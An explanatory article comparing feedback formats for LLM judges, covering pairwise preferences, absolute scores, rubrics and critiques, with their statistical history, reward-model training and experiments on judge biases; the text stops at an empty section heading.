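# Feedback formats for LLM judges: written critiques and multi-dimensional scores compared with pairwise preferences and absolute scores

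## What is an LLM judge, and in what forms can it give feedback?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by another language model. Some judges are general-purpose models given a prompt, while others are trained specifically for the task. A judge receives the user's request, one or more responses and instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a verdict. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ) in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, where J is the judge, each C is a candidate response and R is the result. The judge evaluates a single response when n = 1 and compares two when n = 2. Earlier automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE counted the words that a text shared with a reference text. This works poorly for open-ended requests because two good answers may share almost no phrases.

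People use LLM judges mainly to rank systems and to train them. For example, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a current benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks systems on 91 office tasks within four simulated business projects. Judges check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria and compare submissions in pairs for depth of analysis and for presentation. The firm combines the results into one Elo rating, a number fitted to wins and losses as in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the verdicts come from panels of three judge models made by different companies, to keep any single judge from consistently favouring models related to it.

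In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged answers to open-ended questions during its own training, taking a vote over several verdicts each time. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge must tell a better response from a worse one, voting over six verdicts raised the model's average score from 87.0 to 89.6 percent. Researchers use the term "generative reward model" for a judge that writes its reasoning before giving its verdict, in contrast to reward models that output only a number.

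### One judgment in five formats

A judge's feedback format is the form in which it must give its verdict. To see how much the format matters, suppose a user asks, "Does pasta take longer to cook on a high mountain? Explain in at most two sentences."

Response A reads: "Yes, definitely. The air pressure is lower on a mountain, so water boils at a higher temperature and takes longer to get there."

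Response B reads: "I think it does. The air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. Cooler water cooks the pasta more slowly, though it can depend on things."

Both responses correctly answer yes. Response A gets the physics backwards, since lower pressure lowers the boiling point, but it sounds sure of itself and keeps to two sentences. Response B has the physics right, runs to three sentences and trails off into an empty hedge. A judge that cares most about correctness could express its opinion in any of these ways:

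| Format | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | worse | better |
| Absolute score (1 to 7) | 3 | 5 |
| Multi-dimensional scores (1 to 7 each) | correctness 2, clarity 6, following instructions 7 | correctness 7, clarity 5, following instructions 3 |
| Rubric (10 points) | 4 | 8 |
| – Pasta takes longer (2 points) | yes | yes |
| – Water boils at a lower temperature (4 points) | no | yes |
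| – Cooler water cooks more slowly (2 points) | no | yes |
| – At most two sentences (2 points) | yes | no |
| Critique | "The second sentence has the physics backwards: lower pressure lowers the boiling point." | "The explanation is correct, but it takes three sentences, and the last clause adds nothing." |

In practice, judge prompts combine these formats. With a prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step and then gives one score from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", so a single number covers three qualities. With the prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the judge writes detailed feedback and then gives a score from 0 to 4 on one named attribute. One judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) must mark each of two responses pass or fail on every rubric item and also pick the better response on that item.

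### What each format records and discards

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that selecting one candidate from a set of N carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most one bit, and allowing ties as a third option raises the limit to about 1.6. Even one bit can matter a great deal, because it may separate a perfect candidate from a poor one.

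The bit doesn't record the reason for the preference. From "B is better" nobody can tell whether B won because of its correct physics, its length or its modest tone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box beside a small blue one. A reward model can fit all those comparisons by relying on colour, and later choose a small red box over a large blue one. Colour here is a distractor feature, a property irrelevant to the criterion. The preference also doesn't measure absolute quality. If both pasta answers had been wrong, one of them would still have won. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal exams, similarly objects that a preference alone gives no grade that still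 holds when the group of scripts changes.

An absolute score fixes that last problem because it places a single response on a fixed scale, with no second response for comparison. For this reason, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates absolute scores with uses such as educational feedback, and pairwise judgments with collecting preferences. A 7-point score carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, and only if the judge uses all seven points equally often. A judge that gives half its responses a 5 and the other half a 6 conveys no more than one bit. The score also doesn't show why a response scored low. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the mapping from responses to scores as many-to-one, since quite different errors can lead to the same number. For example, a 3 might go to a response with flawless physics in a language the user cannot read, or to one with a quite different fault.

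Multi-dimensional scoring gives separate scores for named qualities of one response. Three 7-point scores can carry up to 8.4 bits, but they carry less if the judge's sub-scores rise and fall together for reasons outside the text, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the pasta example, the separate scores show that A fails on correctness and B fails on instructions, but they don't determine how much weight correctness should get. A and B both average 5 across their three scores, so B is preferred only if correctness counts more than the other qualities.

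A rubric makes that weighting explicit. It is a list of criteria that someone writes before grading starts, often yes-or-no items with points attached; a checklist has yes-or-no items without points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) expresses the total as r = Σ wₖ · sₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is the response's score on it. For response A this gives 2·1 + 4·0 + 2·0 + 2·1 = 4. The four verdicts carry at most four bits, fewer than the three 7-point scores, but each is the answer to a specific question. The total misses anything that no item covers, such as B's empty hedge. A judge can also grade badly with a good rubric. *SoK* reports a Polish study of an exam for the public-procurement appeals board, in which an LLM judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments at 85 to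 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors.

A critique is written feedback on what is wrong or right with a response. It is the only one of the five formats that can point to the faulty sentence and supply the correction, and no fixed scale limits how much it can contain. *LILO* (2025) reports an optimisation experiment in which one natural-language message could do better than roughly 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons or point ratings. The advantage was largest at the start of the search. However, the messages in this experiment were certain to be informative because they described the preferences the search was trying to satisfy.

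An LLM judge comes with no such assurance. Suppose it had written of response A, "The explanation is accurate and traces a clear causal chain from pressure to cooking time." This critique gives more detail than "B is better", but it is false. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, warn that the output of language models often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. A longer verdict can carry more information, but that information may not be true. Critiques also can't be added or averaged, so anyone who wants a ranking must first convert them into another form. Many developers do this by keeping only the final number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that training typically discards the reasoning that generative reward models write.

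### Reliability and validity

The social sciences have long distinguished between the reliability and the validity of a judgment. Reliability is how consistent the judgment is across runs, prompts and judges. Validity is how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability by making results vary when someone repeats the same procedure, and systematic error reduces validity by pushing results in one direction.

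A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless, and real judges show milder forms of this bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models and asked 16 of them to judge the same pairs several times, in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet its rate of choosing the first position differed by 0.192 from the 0.5 expected of a judge unaffected by order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a deviation of 0.125. Running a judge five times and taking the majority verdict averages out random error, but it doesn't remove a preference for the first position unless the order is also swapped.

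### Measuring agreement with people

Since nobody can observe the "true" quality of a response directly, researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with human graders. They use several statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same judge. Take ten responses that a person and a judge have both scored from 1 to 7:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
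| Person | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which the person and the judge give the same label. In this example, agreement on exact scores is zero because the judge always scores one point lower. If the scores are converted to pass or fail with a pass mark of 4, the person passes eight responses and the judge passes six. They disagree only on responses 7 and 8, so agreement is 80 percent.

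Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders passed responses at their usual rates but independently of each other. Here pₑ = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.55. A judge that passes everything would also agree with the person on eight responses out of ten, but its pₑ would be 0.8 and its kappa zero. For ordered scores, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the full 7-point scale, the strict judge's quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.80.

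Rank correlation compares only the order of the responses, not their scores. Spearman's version runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, so the strict judge gets a 1. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics because a judge with constant severity, meaning a general tendency to score low or high, can correlate strongly with people and still give scores far from theirs. This doesn't affect a ranking of systems, but it can determine whether a student near the pass mark passes.

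Published figures need the same care. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a case with 80 percent raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.59. Norman and colleagues found a wider gap on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Even the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people on 84.9 percent of pairs with a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. With three labels of roughly equal frequency, chance agreement is about one third, so 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the percentage leaves out and the kappa appears to include.

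People also disagree with one another, so a judge cannot be expected to reach a kappa of 1. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human annotators. Agreement with human graders shows that a judge is valid only as far as the human grades are valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that many are, because studies have defined qualities such as fluency so loosely.

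### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes a response, the judge gives it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Rewards count as high or low relative to a baseline, which an older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If the pasta prompt yields four responses with rubric scores of 4, 8, 6 and 6, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so response A gets −1.41, response B gets +1.41 and the other two get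 zero. Training then makes text like B's more likely and text like A's less likely. A widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), that division biases the updates.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, so a judge that scores every response one point lower produces the same advantages. A judge that adds two points for a confident tone changes the advantages when only some responses in the group have that tone. When a coarse scale gives every response in the group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

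The standard formula takes one number per response, whatever format the judge used. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge graded groups of eight responses against an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the training algorithm received a single normalised score for each response. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The trained model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, improved its score from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 validation prompts, but the experimenters had used the same prompts to pick the best checkpoint, which biases the result upward.

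## Why did pairwise preferences and absolute scores become the default?

Psychologists devised pairwise preferences and absolute scores about a century ago to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of a child's handwriting or a person's attitude to a public issue. AI researchers adopted both formats when they began training models on human judgments, and later used them with LLM judges.

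### Measuring without a unit

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to place handwriting samples on a numerical scale when observers say only which of two is better. Observers could not answer "equal". His starting point was that people are inconsistent: the same sample looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. Thurstone defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value. In his simplest case, every sample has the same spread of impressions, and the impression of one sample doesn't affect the impression of the other. The distance between two samples is then

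S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the samples' positions, the unit is the spread of impressions, and x₁₂ is the normal-curve value for the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins. If sample 1 wins 84 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the samples lie 1.41 units apart. If it wins every time, the formula gives no finite distance. The method gets its distances from the observers' disagreements, so it needs some disagreement to work.

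Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, later called this unit "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. If sample A beats B 84 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, then on a single scale A should beat C about 98 percent of the time. If A wins only 70 percent, one scale doesn't describe the three samples well. Thurstone also thought it safe to pool many people's judgments only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a sample.

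Rensis Likert's *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes* (1932) offered a simpler procedure that didn't require anyone to compare statements with one another beforehand. Respondents marked how much they approved of each statement in a questionnaire, typically on a five-step scale, and Likert numbered the steps and added up the answers. AI researchers now use "Likert score" more loosely, often for a single number given to one model response. Such a score loses an advantage of Likert's sum, in which errors on individual statements partly cancel out.

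### From comparisons to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Thurstone's simplest case in 1952, and most reward models rest on it. It gives every response a score s and sets the probability that A beats B at e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)). Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If pasta response B scored 0.8 and pasta response A scored −0.2, the gap would be 1 and B would win with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. Elo ratings use the same curve with different units, in which a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points.

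The formula predicts verdicts from scores. Training a reward model runs in the opposite direction, from known verdicts to unknown scores. The reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives one number, r, for a response. If r_w is its score for the preferred response in a pair and r_l its score for the other, the model assigns that verdict a probability of sigmoid(r_w − r_l). Treating the verdicts as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

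loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to train models that rate political texts. The table shows how the loss behaves.

| Score gap, r_w − r_l | Predicted chance of the actual verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the largest loss and produce the strongest correction. Adding 10 to every score would leave the gaps between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing until someone sets a zero point. However, once trained on pairwise preferences, the reward model can score a single response on its own, which gives something close to an absolute score.

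### Training on human preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this method at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

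Stiennon and colleagues chose comparisons over Likert scores for training, citing research on dialogue evaluation. Political scientists had found a similar advantage in a 2017 study, cited by Licht and colleagues, in which scores derived from people's comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. Stiennon and colleagues did use 7-point scores to analyse the finished models, rating coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately.

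Their labellers supplied much more information than which summary they preferred, but the loss used only that preference. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Their instructions listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those at the top. They then recorded on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, and could add an explanation on the website.

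In one post, a woman planning her wedding was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly reported doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but said only that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four labellers preferred the first and three the second. The Bradley-Terry model would treat this vote as a small difference in quality, a gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29. But the labellers may have seen the same faults and disagreed about whether accuracy or coverage mattered more, and Thurstone excluded that kind of disagreement.

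For reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues used the reward model's score almost directly:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, π the model in training and π₀ the same model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the original. With β at 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 18 for the smaller model, the penalty averaged about 0.9, nearly as large as the score gap that gives the higher-scoring summary a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Subtracting the penalty from the score makes sense only if a difference in scores has a stable meaning, which the Bradley-Terry model provides.

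*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach from summaries to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked several outputs for each prompt, which gave more training data than a single comparison because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise preferences. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result was a strong reason to make preference data the standard for training chatbots.

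### The first leaderboards with LLM judges

Language models soon began to replace the labellers. According to Li and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to train reward models on preferences from a language model, in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations, each with a follow-up question, and its judge, GPT-4, either scored an answer from 1 to 10 or compared two answers. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors asked two anonymous models a question and voted for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result, which concerned choices between two answers, became the best-known argument for using LLM judges.

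AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released the same year, made comparison fully automatic. For each of 805 instructions, a judge compares the model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark reports the share of comparisons the model wins. Both projects soon had to correct for biases. Zheng and colleagues asked the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. A 2024 version of AlpacaEval adjusted the win rate for length.

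Chatbot Arena also became a standard for checking other benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe several projects that built leaderboards with LLM judges and then compared their rankings with established ones such as Chatbot Arena's. A benchmark that produced only written critiques would have had no ranking to compare.

### Why the two formats stuck

A labeller who has read two responses can record a preference with one click, while a useful explanation takes several sentences. This helped Stiennon and colleagues cover more comparisons. They usually collected only one label for each, although taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The project still took thousands of labeller hours because people had to read everything carefully. The saving matters less with LLM judges, which can write a paragraph of criticism in seconds. The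 default has persisted anyway, which suggests that labelling effort was not the only reason for it.

Labels, unlike critiques, are also easy to combine. A researcher can average absolute scores and turn pairwise preferences into win rates or Bradley-Terry scores. Scoring n responses takes n judgments, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. In practice, a sample of the pairs is enough to estimate a scale. One dataset that Licht and colleagues use has 935 political advertisements and 9,489 human comparisons, about 2 percent of the 436,645 possible pairs. Li and colleagues call scoring the most widely adopted protocol overall, and pairwise comparison the most common one for comparing models and producing preference data.

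Pairwise preferences and absolute scores also suit the usual training algorithms, which need one number per response. An absolute score is already a single number, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns preferences into one. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that labellers could also edit outputs or explain their preferences, and that future reward models could learn from this, but they left open how to turn an explanation into a training signal.

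Finally, a researcher can check a judge's label against a human label with one line of code. This advantage has shaped the test sets for judges, which in turn favour judges that give labels.

### What test sets for judges contain

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, assembled a broad collection of these test sets. In one group, each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the metric is how often the judge ranks the chosen response higher. In the other, each example has a single response with a rating from 1 to 5, and the metric is the correlation between the judge's scores and those ratings. The sizes below come from their experiments.

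| Test set | Stored answer | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | preferred response | 2,984 |
| RewardBench 2 | preferred response | 1,825 |
| MT-Bench comparisons | preferred response | 890 |
| JudgeBench | preferred response | 620 |
| FLASK | rating from 1 to 5 | 2,001 |
| BiGGen Bench, human ratings | rating from 1 to 5 | 2,780 |
| BiGGen Bench, GPT-4 ratings | rating from 1 to 5 | 68,805 |

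Neither measure takes account of the judge's reasons. A judge that prefers pasta response B because it sounds modest gets the same credit as one that prefers it because A makes an error about boiling water. Girrbach and colleagues also leave out ties, as Thurstone did, so their accuracy figures cover only pairs with a clear winner. Labels are also attractive because, once the format is a number, a language model can supply far more reference answers than people can, as the two rows for BiGGen Bench show. However, a judge may score well against those answers only because it shares GPT-4's preferences.

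Most of the judge benchmarks that Li and colleagues list likewise report measures such as accuracy, correlation or Cohen's kappa. MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, is an exception because it also grades the judges' analyses. Written reasons are more common in training data, where some datasets include a human rationale with each verdict and others include one written by GPT-4. A developer can therefore train a judge to write critiques and still report only whether its final choices were right.

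### Why a critique is harder to check

Suppose a test set stored this reference critique of pasta response A: "The second sentence has the physics backwards: lower pressure lowers the boiling point." A judge writes, "Water at altitude boils below 100 °C, so this explanation cannot be right." Both critiques identify the same error but share hardly any phrases, so a program that looks for matching text would mark the judge wrong.

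Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE don't solve this. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on summaries, which should be easier to compare because they all describe the same post. When both summaries came from models trained by imitation, ROUGE scored the one people preferred higher in about 57 percent of comparisons. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

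Two valid critiques may also raise different points. One reader of pasta response B might object to its third sentence and another to its empty hedge. If the reference critique mentions only the length, a judge that mentions only the hedge appears to have missed the flaw and reported one that isn't there.

Checking a critique therefore usually takes a second judge, human or machine, to divide the critique and the reference into separate points, decide which points mean the same thing, and assess any point that the reference lacks. Suppose the reference lists both of B's faults, and the critique under test includes the excess length but also a false claim that the physics is wrong. Its recall is 50 percent because it includes one of the two real faults, and its precision is 50 percent because one of its two complaints is correct. Both figures depend on the second judge's matching, which itself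 needs checking against people. A pairwise test set avoids this work because the judge's choice of "A" or "B" can be compared directly with the recorded answer.

### How far rubrics have displaced the default

Rubrics offer a compromise, since each item asks for a judgment about something specific but the answer is still a label. Stiennon and colleagues already used one in 2020. Their scoring guide for labellers described what deserved a 1, a 4 or a 7 on each quality, and capped the accuracy score at 5 for a summary with any claim that the post didn't support. Li and colleagues report that many later judge prompts also included rubrics. These can guide the judge towards one overall score without requiring a separate verdict on each item.

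Since 2025, item-by-item grading has become a visible alternative. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, grades answers against criteria written by physicians, and AA-Briefcase grades office work in a similar way. By 2026, there was enough work on rubric-guided reinforcement learning to justify a survey. These examples show that rubrics have spread, but not what share of benchmarks or training runs now use them. In September 2025, Girrbach and colleagues still described the prevailing approach to open-ended requests as a judge that rates or compares responses, typically on a 5-point scale.

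Rubrics have so far changed what the judge does more than the form of the final result. AA-Briefcase still produces one Elo rating, and the training algorithm in the Autorubric experiment still received one number per response.

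## How far can pairwise preferences and absolute scores be trusted?

Pairwise preferences and absolute scores tend to fail in different ways. Comparing two responses makes small differences between them visible, including irrelevant ones, while a score given in isolation depends on how the judge uses the scale. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by adding irrelevant features to responses and counting how often the verdicts changed.

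### Planting irrelevant features

Tripathi and colleagues use the term "distracted evaluation" for a judge that has clear instructions to assess one criterion but lets something else change its verdict. Let x be the prompt, y a response, p the criterion and f a distractor feature. Adding f turns y into y_f. If the edit leaves the response equally good on the criterion, the judge's evaluation R shouldn't change either. The judge is distracted when

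R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

The experiments used three distractors: assertiveness (confident phrasing), prolixity (wordier and more complex language) and sycophancy (a flattering, overly agreeable tone). For example, one MT-Bench question describes passengers getting on and off a bus and asks how many boarded at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but the original response gives 15. The assertive version of that response is "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

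The judges were four open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In the pairwise format, each judge saw every pair in both orders and could choose A, B or a tie. In the absolute format, it scored a single response from 1 to 7. On MT-Bench, the researchers first recorded which of two responses the judge preferred. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to add a distractor to the losing response without changing its content, and asked the judge again. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten response.

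| Distractor | Flips with absolute scores | Flips with pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolixity | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges as a group were no more resistant to distractors than smaller ones. The pairwise flip rate, averaged over the distractors, was 37.8 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 32.8 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one.

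For a second test, Tripathi and colleagues built IFEval-TweakSet, 400 prompts adapted from an existing benchmark. Each prompt combines a question with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. When two responses follow all three instructions and differ only in a distractor, the correct verdict is a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the judge, but pairwise verdicts tied in only 2 to 7 percent, even though the judges' prompt allowed ties.

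### What the low flip rate leaves open

The 9 percent figure can't establish validity by itself, because a useless judge that gave every response a 5 would never flip and would get a perfect tie rate on IFEval-TweakSet. Tripathi and colleagues say that their MT-Bench experiment doesn't measure accuracy.

In one test, each prompt had a response that followed all three formatting instructions and others that broke one, two or three of them. Only the faulty responses were made more assertive. To pass, a judge had to rate the faithful response higher, so a judge that scored everything alike would fail. The two large judges passed when they gave absolute scores, with or without the assertive tone. Their pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the faulty response sounded assertive, especially if it broke only one or two instructions.

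This rules out the uniform-score explanation for two judges, one distractor and a task with mechanical rules. It provides little evidence about the small judges, or about open-ended questions such as those in MT-Bench, where nobody checked which response should have won.

In the leaderboard experiment, Tripathi and colleagues calculated Elo ratings for six chatbots on MT-Bench, once from pairwise verdicts and once from absolute scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. In the pairwise ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably. The absolute ranking changed less, but it was inaccurate. It placed GPT-4, widely regarded as the strongest of the six, in the bottom three with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

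The tie rates are also hard to interpret. Tripathi and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability that the judge assigned to it. If a judge assigns 80 percent to a 6 and 20 percent to a 7, the weighted score is 6.20, and if it assigns 78 and 22 percent, the score is 6.22. Two differently worded responses would almost never get exactly the same weighted score. Yet the paper defines a tie as identical scores, reports ties in up to 93 percent of cases and states no rounding rule. Presumably the researchers rounded the weighted scores or used the judge's most likely score instead. In that case, responses with weighted scores of 6.2 and 6.4 would count as tied, while in a pairwise comparison a 52 percent probability for A could count as a preference.

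This choice affects the results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely score produced more ties than any other method tested, and that the probability-weighted mean was more accurate. Some of the gap in tie rates may therefore come from how the researchers read the scores. Rounding could also lower the absolute flip rate, because a rewritten response that only ties with the other response doesn't count as a flip.

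Some of the supposed ties may not be ties. In one published example, the instructions forbid the words "yes" and "no" in an answer about the Arctic climate. The original answer complies, but the assertive version says "this is no place for the faint of heart", which breaks the rule if the rule is read literally. A careful judge should therefore prefer the original.

The MT-Bench experiment also lacked a neutral rewrite for comparison. The model that edited the responses was much newer than the chatbots that wrote them, so it may have improved the prose along with the tone. Because the researchers edited only losing responses, any improvement in the prose could only add flips. But both formats were tested with the same kinds of edit, so this can't easily explain why judgments flipped almost four times as often in one format as in the other. The experiment gives good reason to think that comparisons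 amplified the effect of distractors on these judges, though the exact ratio is less certain.

The results also cover only the two default formats. In their limitations section, Tripathi and colleagues suggest written feedback and separate feedback on several dimensions for future work. They also suggest asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict.

Some distractors occur naturally, such as the language an answer is written in. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer written in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. Language also affects absolute scores. Earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that judges give lower scores to answers in languages with little training data.

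### When a second response helps

Comparison can also improve a judge's scores. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, studied whether LLM judges can tell how closely a response resembles a native speaker's writing. Their dataset has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two responses that at least three people rated from 1 to 5. The human raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. This statistic resembles kappa but allows more than two raters and ordered scores.

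Eight judges scored responses either one at a time or two side by side. The researchers used the scores to determine a win, loss or tie, instead of asking the judges which response was better. On average, these outcomes agreed with the human ratings 41 percent of the time when the judge saw one response and 57 percent when it saw both. Guessing among the three outcomes would give about 33 percent.

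The scores also improved. Whitehouse and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the five possible scores and weights all five equally. The average macro-F1 rose from 26.5 to 35.9 out of 100. Showing the judge three graded examples helped less than showing it a second, ungraded response to the same prompt.

The results of *MENLO* and Tripathi and colleagues are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. A second response gives the judge a reference point, which helps it notice that one text sounds more natural but could also help it notice that one sounds more confident. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, without planted distractors. Their hybrid format also had the judge see both responses and give each an absolute score, whereas Tripathi and colleagues'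 pairwise judges had to pick a winner or declare a tie.

In *LLM-to-Flow Distillation*, De Santi, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) found a further difference between the size of a score and the order it implies. They asked three recent models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, to judge peptides, crystals and small molecules on properties that software can calculate, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. The models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 100, were often far from the true values, and their estimates of the difference between two designs were no better.

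The order of the designs was more useful than the size of their scores. The researchers compared four ways of getting an order: scoring each design separately, ranking a list, sorting a batch into positive and negative with the option to abstain, and comparing pairs directly. All four ordered pairs of designs correctly more often than chance, and the three cheaper methods matched or exceeded direct comparison. Relative judgments were therefore more reliable than raw scores, but this isn't an argument for asking pairwise questions, because separate scores also gave a usable order even though their sizes were wrong.

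Earlier work had shown that absolute scores and pairwise preferences often disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses from people and from a language model. They reported that the two formats could yield contradictory preferences for about 60 percent of the data. Ties appear to account for much of this. People called two responses equal in 31 percent of direct comparisons, but their ratings implied a tie in 41 percent. When the ratings gave a clear winner, the direct comparison agreed more often than not. The 60 percent figure describes judges from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

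### Sensitivity to order

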